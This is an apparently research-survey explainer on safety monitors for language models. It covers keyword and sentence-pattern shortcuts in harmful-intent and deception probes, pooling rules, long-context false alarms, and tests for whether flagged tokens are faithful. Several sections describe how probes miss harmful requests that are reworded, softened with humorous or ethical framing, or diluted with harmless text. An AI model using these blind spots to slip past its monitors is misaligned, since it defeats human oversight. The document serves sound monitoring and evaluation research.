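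Islam and Surdeanu also masked the words that the joint model had marked most confidently and ran it again. On AEGIS2.0, masking three words lowered its F1 for detecting unsafe prompts from 87.8 to 37.8. On WildGuardMix, F1 fell only from 88.0 to 77.7 for the model trained on that dataset. That model still detected most of the unsafe prompts without the three words it had marked as the strongest reasons for flagging them.

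## Do safety monitors rely on keywords and other shortcuts?

Many safety monitors rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without being what the label is about. How much they do so depends on the training data, the pooling rule and the texts they score. A faithful map can expose this reliance, as in the office-network chat where deleting "tonight" stopped the alarm. Pathology models can also learn shortcuts, such as staining differences between hospitals.

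### When is a flagged word a shortcut?

Whether a word is a shortcut depends on what the monitor is meant to predict. EleutherAI's probe that put its weight on gender-related words used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) says each biography is labeled with one of 28 occupations and a gender inferred from pronouns. A probe should give "she" a high weight if it predicts gender, but doing so is a shortcut if it predicts occupation. EleutherAI doesn't specify which label its probe predicted, so the example may show a shortcut or a probe working as intended.

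Researchers often use these biographies to study shortcuts in predicting occupation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training set in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, and a balanced set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. A classifier that detected only gender would be perfect on the first set and right half the time on the second. Real classifiers use a mixture of gender and other cues. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that some of the features with large effects on this task respond to medical or academic terms, while others detect "he" or female names.

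A faithful map of such a classifier might shade "she" in a nurse's biography. A developer can't judge from the map alone whether this is acceptable, because they must first decide what the label should mean. The balanced set then measures how much the classifier depends on gender. For a chat monitor, the equivalent would be a test set in which "credentials" is equally common in harmful and harmless chats.

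### Sentence patterns and trigger words

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes used only the last token's activation, so they had no token weights to show. But an attention probe trained on the same prompts could learn the same shortcuts.

Wang and colleagues' probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training. The researchers then trained probes on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one of two harmful ones, and tested them on other datasets. Across seven language models, the probes detected 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, a drop of 56 to 99 percentage points. Accuracy on harmless prompts from another dataset, Dolly, fell by only 4 to 21 points.

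A threshold that was too high for the new datasets could explain some missed prompts, but not all of this result. When the harmful training prompts came from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of the harmless Dolly prompts. The reason may be the form of the prompts, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to flag questions would miss harmful commands and flag harmless questions.

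Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on the same datasets it was trained on was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. Wording alone was therefore enough to separate the datasets, but this doesn't show that the probes relied on it.

In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and kept the rest of the wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts. GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts from two of the datasets without changing their meaning, and most of the false alarms disappeared.

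| Language model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and rephrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the probes flagged. Since both versions of each prompt were harmless, the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. The training data did little to train the probes to use anything other than phrasing, because its harmless prompts came from general collections and rarely had the same form as the harmful ones. Adding harmless prompts with matching forms might have prevented many of the false alarms.

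The probes also responded to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a dataset of questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

A map could help a reviewer notice a trigger word like "kill". A sentence pattern is harder to notice because it consists of ordinary words such as "how" and "make". The activation of a later token may also summarize the whole pattern, so the reviewer might see only the question mark shaded.

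Changing the layer or classifier type didn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The models could therefore recognize the harm, but the probes had not learned to use that ability.

### Why pooling can favor single words

Keywords are a particular problem for monitors for biological and chemical weapons, because scientists use many of the same terms as attackers. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that adding harmless training examples is not enough to prevent false alarms, because the pooling rule also contributes to them. An earlier Anthropic probe was trained on many harmless examples and still raised false alarms.

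With maximum pooling, training on a text adjusts the probe only through the highest-scoring token. If "anthrax" already has the highest value in a harmful chat, training raises it further and learns nothing from the rest of the request. Softmax pooling can have a similar effect. Writing $v_j$ for a token's value, $a_j$ for its weight, $s$ for the score and $\phi$ for the temperature, the score changes with each value at the rate

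$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial v_j} = a_j\left(1 + \frac{v_j - s}{\phi}\right)$$

Four tokens with values 0, 0, 4 and −1 have a score of 3.83 at a temperature of 1. The score rises at a rate of 1.12 as the third token's value increases, and falls slightly as any of the others increases. Training to raise the score of this harmful text would therefore push the highest value up and the others slightly down. At a temperature of 5, the effect is milder because all four rates are positive, so training would push every value up.

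Training on harmless texts tends to weaken a probe's reliance on a word like "anthrax", because a high value for the word in a biology lesson counts as an error. But if the word is much more common in attacks, relying on it may still reduce the probe's overall training error.

The earlier Anthropic probe first averages token values over a sliding window of 16 tokens. In training, it gives the windows softmax weights, so the highest-scoring ones dominate. He and colleagues instead average the $K$ highest windows equally:

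$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar{z}_t, \qquad \bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Here $z_t$ is a token's value, including a constant, and $\bar{z}_t$ is the average of these values over the window ending at token $t$. With $K = 8$, which worked best, a text gets a high score only if eight windows together have high averages. In a harmless text, training has to keep the averages of the eight most suspicious windows low.

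Averaging the top eight windows doesn't guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence, because the windows can overlap. If one token has a value of 80 and its neighbors are all 0, each of the 16 windows that contain it averages 5. The mean of the top eight is then also 5, the same as the highest window alone. The case for the method therefore depends more on its results than on this argument.

He and colleagues also penalize uneven scores in harmless texts:

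$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar{z}_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar{z}_t/2)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps a number to the range from 0 to 1, so high-scoring windows count more, and $\mu$ is the average of the window scores with weights $p_t$. If three windows score −2, −2 and 6, the penalty is about 14.8, and training adds 0.01 times this value to the loss. Three windows that all score 2 have no penalty, but the rest of the loss still pushes their scores down. He and colleagues describe the penalty as favoring evidence in a continuous passage. But the formula ignores the order of the windows, so it discourages spikes without requiring the remaining evidence to be in one place.

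The penalty excludes harmful texts because the evidence of harm can be in several places, such as a request and a later follow-up. Including those texts usually made detection worse.

### Did the new pooling rule help?

On biology texts, the new rule improved detection at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% compared with the earlier probe. The paper also reports a 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC, a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lowest ones. That gain is a difference in percentage points, so the 35.55% may also be. The table shows how much each change added, in percent.

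| How the probe combines windows | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax weights | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Softmax weights and penalty | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 |
| Top eight | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Top eight and penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

Since the training data stayed the same, the gains support the claim that pooling matters. They were smaller on chemistry texts, at 1.7 to 2.8 points, and were at most 1.1 points on the general high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues used.

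One result doesn't fit the explanation so well. Mean pooling shouldn't favor spikes, yet on a difficult set of biology conversations, the mean probe for Gemma 2 had a log-space AUROC of 26.12, compared with 73.14 for the softmax probe and 73.99 for the new probe. Avoiding spikes is not enough, perhaps because averaging also dilutes the harmful part of a long conversation.

He and colleagues then tested keywords directly. They chose about 64 terms associated with biological weapons and 12 innocent contexts, including crossword clues, typo corrections and questions about word origins. One language model wrote a prompt for each combination of term and context, and another rated how suspicious each prompt looked. They kept the 448 prompts with the most innocent rating.

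Every probe, including the new one, did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier had a similar drop, so the weakness isn't limited to probes. The new probe beat the earlier one by 1.53 points of AUROC with Llama and 2.66 with Qwen, modest gains for a method designed to reduce reliance on keywords.

In one example, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too much like a real disease. Only the earlier probe flagged the question. To compare the probes, He and colleagues calculated, for each token, the share of real attacks that the monitor would miss if its threshold were set at that token's score. A high number on a harmless token means that avoiding this false alarm would require missing many real attacks.

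These token scores are running averages, in which each new token contributes 10% and the previous average 90%. The effect of "Neo-Ebola" therefore takes about seven tokens to fall by half. A map of these scores could shade several ordinary words because they follow the name.

Most of the probes, including the new one, still failed on questions about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. He and colleagues acknowledge that performance also declines in long professional conversations full of technical terms, where the evidence can look consistent even when the conversation is harmless. Requiring more evidence doesn't help when such a conversation contains plenty of it. They didn't test the probe against attackers who know how it works and might add harmless text to dilute the signal.

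### Lies, jokes and lines in a play

Deception monitors can mistake a false statement for an attempt to deceive. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on examples with instructions to be honest or deceptive about simple facts, and the other on role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie. In their tests, the model was openly joking, playing a character or repeating someone else's words, so every alarm counted as a false positive.

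Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the replies when the model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only" or recited a deceptive line as an actor. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-plays flagged 96% of the replies and the other probe flagged only 4%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false information or the topic of deception instead of the intent to deceive. The low rates for paraphrases and translations are harder to interpret because the example replies surround the deceptive line with harmless text, such as a sentence introducing the paraphrase. Both probes averaged over the whole reply, so this text could have lowered the score even if the deceptive line alone would have scored high.

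A map of a sarcastic reply might shade exactly the false words. That would be good localization for a monitor meant to detect false statements, but a false alarm for one meant to detect deception. As with the biographies, whether the shading is correct depends on the label. Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other probes, training data or models.

### Long texts and security questions

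Length alone can set off a monitor that uses maximum pooling. If one in a million harmless tokens exceeded the threshold at random, a 6,000-token chat would have a 0.6% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance.

Kramár and colleagues found false alarms of this kind when they tested probes for Gemini on harmless prompts, mostly code, that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Every probe in the table except the last was trained only on short texts.

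| Probe | False alarms on short coding prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Sum of each head's maximum | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Sum of each head's maximum, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, scored with maximums | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
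| Attention, trained on long texts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The paper attributes excessive alarms on long prompts to the attention probe's softmax, but that probe raised none in the reported results. Training on long texts reduced the share of attacks the probe missed to 1.3%, but took 22 times the resources. The paper doesn't identify the tokens that caused the false alarms, which may have been security terms in the code or rare tokens.

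Harmless questions about security are a closer equivalent to the keyword test. One example in the paper is a question about how attackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of such questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same task, flagged 14.1% of the questions and 19.7% of the conversations.

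This was partly a choice, because Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a security question when they set the thresholds. A monitor set this way can have a very low overall false alarm rate while repeatedly flagging security professionals' work.

### Does a monitor need the model's original computations?

Activation monitors are appealing partly because they might detect something a reader of the text can't. If they mostly use information also in the text, they have more opportunity to rely on wording. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much the original activations add.

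Their monitors predicted whether a language model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. Each monitor was a small set of added weights that let the model answer a question about the preceding conversation. These monitors don't assign weights to individual tokens, but they can use activations from the entire conversation.

Oldfield and colleagues trained some monitors on activations from the original conversation and others on activations from altered versions. They altered the conversation by paraphrasing it, putting the same text into a single message, or adding a system prompt. All the monitors had to predict what the model had done in the original conversation.

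In the tests with user hints, monitors using the original activations averaged an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the language model. Monitors trained on the single-message version averaged 0.95 to 0.97, and those trained on paraphrases averaged 0.87 to 0.91. Across both tasks, monitors using the original activations outperformed those using the best altered version by at most 0.014.

Oldfield and colleagues found that the original activations often helped noticeably more on conversations in which paraphrasing changed whether the hint made a difference. These conversations were harder for every monitor. The original computations therefore matter in some cases, even though the average gain is small.

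The results don't show that the monitors rely on keywords. When a model processes the same text in a different format, the new activations can again encode the text's meaning as well as its wording, so a monitor could do well on them by using either. But high accuracy is weak evidence that a monitor has detected a hidden process in the model, because a monitor can reach most of that accuracy without the original activations.

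### Where probes generalize well

Other probes have done much better on unfamiliar data than those of Wang and colleagues. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and attempts to elicit harmful replies. The average AUROC was above 0.91. A probe that had memorized only the wording of its training data would probably not do so well.

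The way McKenzie and colleagues prepared their training data may have helped. GPT-4o's first high-stakes and low-stakes examples relied too much on certain words, so the researchers had it invent varied situations and then write messages in different tones, styles and languages. They also trained a word-counting classifier and removed examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" made the label easy to predict. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, combined existing datasets whose wording differed in obvious ways.

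The two studies also used different measures. Wang and colleagues counted correct decisions at a fixed threshold, while the other study used AUROC, which measures only how well a monitor ranks texts and can hide a serious shortcut. Suppose a monitor ranks texts perfectly except for the 2% of harmless chats that contain a certain keyword, which it scores above every harmful chat. Its AUROC is still 0.98. But to keep false alarms at 1%, its threshold must be so high that it detects no harmful chats.

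McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and having a stronger monitor check the flagged cases. Training the probe on as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where it would be used significantly improved its results.

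Even this probe relied on shortcuts, some of which made it miss high-stakes requests. Humor could lower its scores, and so could ethical language, as in a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". Low-stakes phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes caused errors in serious situations.

In another example, a request mentioned a signal jammer. The word "jammer" had a high value, but the probe gave its highest weights to "research" and "purposes", which had lower values, and classified the request as low-stakes. A map of weights would shade those reassuring words and a map of values would shade "jammer", so a reviewer would need both to see that the stated purpose had outweighed the evidence of risk.

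## How can a reviewer test a flagged token?

The most direct way to test a flagged token is to change the chat and score it again. A reviewer can learn different things from different changes, so one is usually not enough.

Suppose the office-network chat scores 3 and the threshold is 1. The darkest word is "credentials", in the line "Use the admin credentials from last week." Forty lines later, the user asks for a script that copies the payroll database to a private server. The table shows what five tests could reveal.

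| Test | If the score falls below 1 | If the score stays above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop "credentials" from the pool | The alarm depended on that token's activation | Other tokens have enough evidence, though some of it may come from the word |
| Delete the word and rerun the model | The alarm depended on the word, or the gap lowered the score | The rest of the chat is enough |
| Keep only the flagged tokens | They are not enough by themselves | They are enough, but other tokens might be too |
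| Keep the word and make the request harmless | The alarm depended on the request | The monitor raises a false alarm, perhaps because of the word |
| Keep the request and remove the word | The monitor misses the request without the word | The monitor detects the request without the word |

### Dropping a token and deleting a word

Dropping a token from the pool and deleting its word from the text can give different results, because only deletion changes the activations of later tokens. If later tokens carry evidence that came from "credentials", dropping that token may barely change the score, while deleting the word lowers it a lot. If the flagged token is the full stop after the payroll request, its activation may summarize the request, so dropping it lowers the score sharply. Deleting the full stop may change almost nothing, because the next token then carries a similar summary.

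Deletion also creates unnatural text. Few people would write "Use the admin from last week", and the probe's training chats probably contained little like it, so the score could fall because the sentence is odd rather than because the deleted word mattered. Deleting a token also shifts the position of every later token and can change how the software splits the text into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids these problems by leaving the token in place and preventing the model from attending to it. A reviewer who did the same would also have to drop the token from the pool, because the probe could otherwise still use its activation.

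A reviewer can also replace the flagged token instead of deleting it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many researchers replace tokens with a fixed baseline to keep the length stable. *ICE* (2026) reports that faithfulness results differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how the tokens were removed. In 18 of 56 English tests that used deletion, explanations did worse than randomized ones. Replacement words taken from similar text make the result more natural, but they may preserve some of the evidence, which can make a faithful explanation look less faithful.

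As a simple safeguard, the reviewer can delete a few other nouns from the chat, one at a time. If deleting "printer" lowers the score as much as deleting "credentials", the reviewer has learned little about "credentials".

### The removal method can change the verdict

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the September 2026 study of breast MRI scans, shows how much these choices matter. The researchers removed patches in ranked order, as Hense and colleagues did. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is more faithful. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights from every layer with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of GradCAM.

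| Order of removal | Black patches | White patches | Scan's lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method was within 0.01 of a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, which hides a patch from the model without painting over it, HiResCAM beat the random order by 0.095. The black value was darker than anything in the real scans, so a black patch probably disrupted the model wherever it was.

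GradCAM also did best when the researchers started from an empty scan and restored the patches in order. But gradient attention rollout did best over the first 30% of removals. Those early removals matter most to a reviewer who sees only the 20 darkest tokens of a chat.

GradCAM succeeded partly because its maps differ for each diagnosis, whereas an attention map is the same for all of them. When the researchers averaged GradCAM's maps over the three possible diagnoses, its result worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for plain attention from the last layer. Comparing a monitor's weights with its contributions is uneven in the same way, because only the contributions have a sign. The MRI model was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the ranking might differ for a stronger model.

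### Keeping only the flagged tokens

Keeping only the flagged tokens in the pool is too easy a test. With one head, the score is a weighted average of the token values, so a chat that scores 3 must contain a token with a value of at least 3. That token would set off the alarm by itself, even if it had little weight in the full chat. In the monitor that flagged chats without a ticket number, almost any token would pass this test. The reviewer should also run it on random sets with the same number of tokens.

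If a reviewer keeps only the flagged words, the result may be a fragment like "credentials quietly tonight", which doesn't resemble a real chat. Keeping the whole sentences that contain those words is more realistic.

Jung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *ReaMIL*, expressed sufficiency as a number for tissue slides. They added a small network that selects patches and trained it so that the selected patches alone would give the correct label a probability of at least 90%. Training also favored small, compact selections and penalized support for the correct label in the leftover patches. They then revealed patches from the highest rank down and counted how many the model needed:

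$$\text{smallest sufficient } K = \min\{K : p(K) \ge 0.9\}$$

Here $p(K)$ is the probability that the model gives the correct label from only the top $K$ patches. Lung cancer slides had about 6,000 patches, as many as the office-network chat has tokens, and the model needed 8.2 of them on average. It needed 16.0 for breast cancer and 7.2 for prostate cancer. The selector didn't make classification worse. AUROC on the lung slides was 0.983 with it and 0.969 without it.

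The penalty on leftover patches was important. Without it, the selector kept 92% of the lung patches, and the leftovers still gave the correct label an average probability of 0.41.

Jung and colleagues trained their model to make small sets sufficient, so these small numbers don't show that small sets would be enough for an ordinary attention model. For a single-head attention probe, the smallest sufficient set in the pool always has one token. Counting how many tokens the reviewer must drop before the alarm stops, as Serrano and Smith did with words, would be more informative. If the count is 2,000, three shaded words are a poor summary of the evidence.

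### Rewriting the request

Removing tokens shows what the score depends on, but rewriting can show whether the monitor responds to the harm. The reviewer writes a harmless version of the request and scores both versions with and without the keyword. To remove "credentials" without leaving a gap, the reviewer can write "login details". The results might look like this:

| Request | With "credentials" | Without it |
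|---|---|---|
| Copy the payroll database to a private server | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copy the user's own photos to a private server | 2.5 | 0.0 |

In this case, the keyword adds 2.5 to the score whatever the user asks for, and the harm adds only 0.5. The monitor was right about the original chat, but it would miss the same theft request without the keyword and flag someone who used the keyword when asking to back up photos. Scores of 2.8 for the theft without the keyword and 0.2 for the photos with it would instead show that the monitor responds mainly to the request.

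A single rewrite can mislead because it changes more than whether the sentence is harmful. "Login details" might also be a trigger. Wang and colleagues found that the pattern of a sentence could cause most of a probe's false alarms. The reviewer should try several wordings and have someone who can't see the scores judge whether each version is harmful. The study by He and colleagues applied the harmless half of this test on a larger scale, using 448 innocent prompts about biological weapons.

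### Removing words and retraining

Removing words leaves gaps in a text, which are less unnatural to a model retrained on texts that contain them. Madsen and colleagues masked the 10% of words ranked most important in every text, trained a new model on the masked texts and measured how well it classified. They repeated this for larger shares, up to 90%. If the ranking is faithful, performance should fall faster than when they mask random words.

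Redundant evidence complicates this test. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "really liked", so a new model can still classify the review correctly. The original ranking may still have been faithful, since the original model could classify the review without the second sentence. Their recursive version therefore recomputes the ranking with each new model before masking more words. If the new model relies on "liked", a faithful measure will rank that word highly and the next round will mask it.

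They summarized each curve as a percentage:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the measure's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and performance with every word masked}}$$

A measure that matches random masking scores zero, and one that does worse scores below zero. The table gives the results for BiLSTM models with attention, the kind at the center of the 2019 debate. The last column shows the best of three gradient methods on each dataset, so the comparison favors gradients.

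| Dataset | Attention | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 |
| IMDb | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 |
| bAbI, one supporting sentence | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| bAbI, two supporting sentences | 75.4 | 66.7 |
| bAbI, three supporting sentences | 77.7 | 73.0 |

The bAbI datasets contain questions about short artificial stories. Attention was clearly worse than the best gradient method only on SST. But attention's score was 66.5 for diabetes and 7.6 for anemia, although both tasks used hospital records of about 2,200 words and the same kind of model. So a good result for one monitor is weak evidence about another, even if both score similar chats.

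Performance usually dropped most over the first 10% or 20% of words, which suggests the measures rank the top words best. But 10% of the office-network chat is 600 tokens, far more than a reviewer would examine. In a smaller test, Madsen and colleagues masked up to ten words, one at a time, and attention still did well on diabetes, IMDb and bAbI.

Masking can also reveal the label. If a measure leads researchers to mask "bad" only in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" is positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make a measure look less faithful than it is, but not more.

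Each step trains a new model, so the test evaluates a type of model and not the particular monitor that flagged a chat. A developer could save time by dropping tokens from the pool and retraining only the probe. But the remaining activations would still carry information from the dropped tokens, so the new probe might do well even if the original weights were faithful.

### Planting a known shortcut

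Explanation methods can disagree completely about how important a word is. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give the example of a review in which one method ranked "eastwood" as the most important token, two ranked it lowest and a fourth put it in the middle. To find out which methods to trust, they trained classifiers to rely on a cue they had chosen and checked whether each method found it.

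They added made-up tokens to copies of real texts and labeled each copy according to those tokens. The altered copies made the training set 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In a harder version, these tokens counted only if a third token was also present. In another, the order of two tokens determined the label.

The researchers then confirmed that the classifiers had learned the cue. On test texts whose labels followed the cue, classifiers trained with the cue were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time. The classifiers trained with the cue must therefore have relied on it to label those texts.

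For BERT, ranking tokens by the size of their gradient had a precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the cue, of at least 0.99 on seven of nine combinations of dataset and cue, and at least 0.87 on the other two. For BiLSTM models, the same method had a precision of only about 0.5 on most combinations. Multiplying the gradient by the input found the single-token cue perfectly in BiLSTMs, but its precision fell to 0.35 on movie reviews when the cue depended on a third token. LIME did worse on average when it erased words than when it replaced them with a placeholder.

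A developer could test an attention probe with the method of Bastings and colleagues, who did not test attention weights themselves. The developer would add one code word to some training chats and label those chats harmful, add another to other chats and label those harmless, and train a new probe. A map of weights might shade both code words equally, while a map of contributions should give them opposite signs. Because the language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, the probe might also rely on the token after the code word. The developer should decide in advance whether flagging that token counts as a hit.

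A map that reveals a code word may not reveal a sentence pattern or a missing ticket number. Madsen and colleagues also point out that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted cue than on ordinary texts.

### Could the flagged token look unusual by chance?

A monitor that searches 6,000 tokens will always find some that look unusual. Suppose it flags any token whose measurement is more than 2 standard deviations above normal, and a harmless token reaches 2.1. Among harmless tokens that pass this threshold, 79% will reach 2.1 or more, so the result is unremarkable. An ordinary significance test makes it look like strong evidence, with a probability of 0.018, because the test ignores the fact that every flagged token is above 2. Once the test accounts for the threshold, a flagged token would have to reach about 3.05 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

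This correction is the idea behind selective inference. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, applied it to patches with high attention. For each one, they found the most similar patches from normal slides and chose the most central of these for comparison. They then calculated

$$p = P\big(T \ge T_{\text{observed}} \mid \text{same selection}\big)$$

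where $T$ is the distance between the flagged patch and the normal one. The condition restricts the calculation to data that would have led to the same flag and the same comparison patch.

In a simulation with a very strict attention threshold, an ordinary test marked far too many normal items as significant, while the corrected test marked close to the intended 5%. With a looser threshold, the ordinary test marked too few, because choosing a similar normal item for comparison makes the distance smaller.

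On CAMELYON16, the corrected test found a significant difference for 3.7% of the flagged patches on normal slides and 57.0% on slides with large tumors. A Bonferroni correction, the standard adjustment for multiple comparisons, reduced the second figure to 11.7%. Some of the flagged patches on the slides with large tumors may have been normal tissue, so the 57.0% isn't a detection rate.

The test shows whether a patch differs from normal tissue, not whether it affected the score. In a chat, a flagged sentence in Welsh might differ significantly from every reference sentence without contributing to the alarm. The method also assumes that the noise is Gaussian with a known variance. Hashimoto and colleagues shortened each patch's list from 1,536 numbers to 192 to keep the calculation stable. Activations would be harder to handle because they have 8,192 numbers and also depend on the surrounding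 text.

### What reviewers do with highlights

Even a faithful map helps only if the reviewer interprets it correctly. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people notice a shortcut they don't already suspect. They asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts.

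When the classifier relied on a shortcut, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Among people who had no warning, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, the middle of the scale. With a warning, only TCAV led people to reject the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, so the user must already suspect a particular concept.

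Heatmaps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues took heatmaps for dog photographs with an added tag and compared each one with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for classifiers that didn't. A reviewer who suspected the tag would have found it highlighted in both cases. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown shortcuts, and evaluates them by comparing models with and without a shortcut. A reviewer usually has only one monitor and can't make that comparison.

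Studies have found that highlighting text can save time without improving decisions. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a language model's answers were correct, and some saw highlights linking each answer to facts in the question. The highlights reduced the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. They raised accuracy on correct answers from 79% to 84% but lowered it on wrong answers from 72% to 55%, because students became more willing to accept the answers. At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. If a monitor's highlights similarly make reviewers more willing to accept an alarm, they will do the most harm where false alarms are common.

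Highlights may also have little effect. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), people correcting automatic speech transcripts lowered the word error rate by 0.47 without highlights and by 0.48 or 0.45 with them, depending on the threshold. Ten participants called the highlights irritating, and seven said they eventually ignored them.

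A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review was thorough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people who supervised AI agents ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

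Replacing highlights with sentences may make an explanation more convincing without making it more faithful. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 people two kinds of explanation for why a classifier had called a review fake. People rated explanations written by a language model as easier to understand and more persuasive than highlighted words. The researchers based the written explanations on cues people already use to judge reviews, which may not be the cues the classifier used.

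None of these experiments used a safety monitor. A company could run an experiment with one by giving reviewers a mix of real attacks and false alarms, with the map hidden for half of them.

### Live checks and occasional audits

The cost of these tests ranges from simple arithmetic to thousands of runs of the language model.

| Test | Main cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Drop tokens from the pool | Arithmetic on stored weights and values | Every flagged chat |
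| Delete or hide one flagged word | One run of the model | Chats that go to a reviewer |
| Rewrite the request | Time to write and judge each version, plus one run each | Serious or disputed cases, and regular test sets |
| Plant a shortcut | Activations for the added chats and a new probe | Audit before release |
| Find the smallest sufficient set with ReaMIL | Training a selector along with the classifier | Monitors designed for it |
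| Selective inference | A set of normal examples, a noise estimate and a calculation for each flag | Research or an occasional audit |
| Remove words and retrain | New activations for all training texts at every step | Audit of a monitor's design |

Dropping tokens takes little enough compute for live monitoring. For a probe with one head, the company needs to store only each token's weight and value, which comes to 12,000 numbers for the office-network chat. The software can then calculate the effect of dropping each token and shade the chat by that effect instead of by weight.

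Testing a flagged token by deleting it takes one run, and a model such as Llama can reuse its stored computations for everything before that token. Testing every token in a 6,000-token text this way would take 6,000 runs. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reduces this number by removing tokens in groups, which takes one run per group plus one for the original text. Ten groups would take 11 runs, but each result would apply to a group of 600 tokens.

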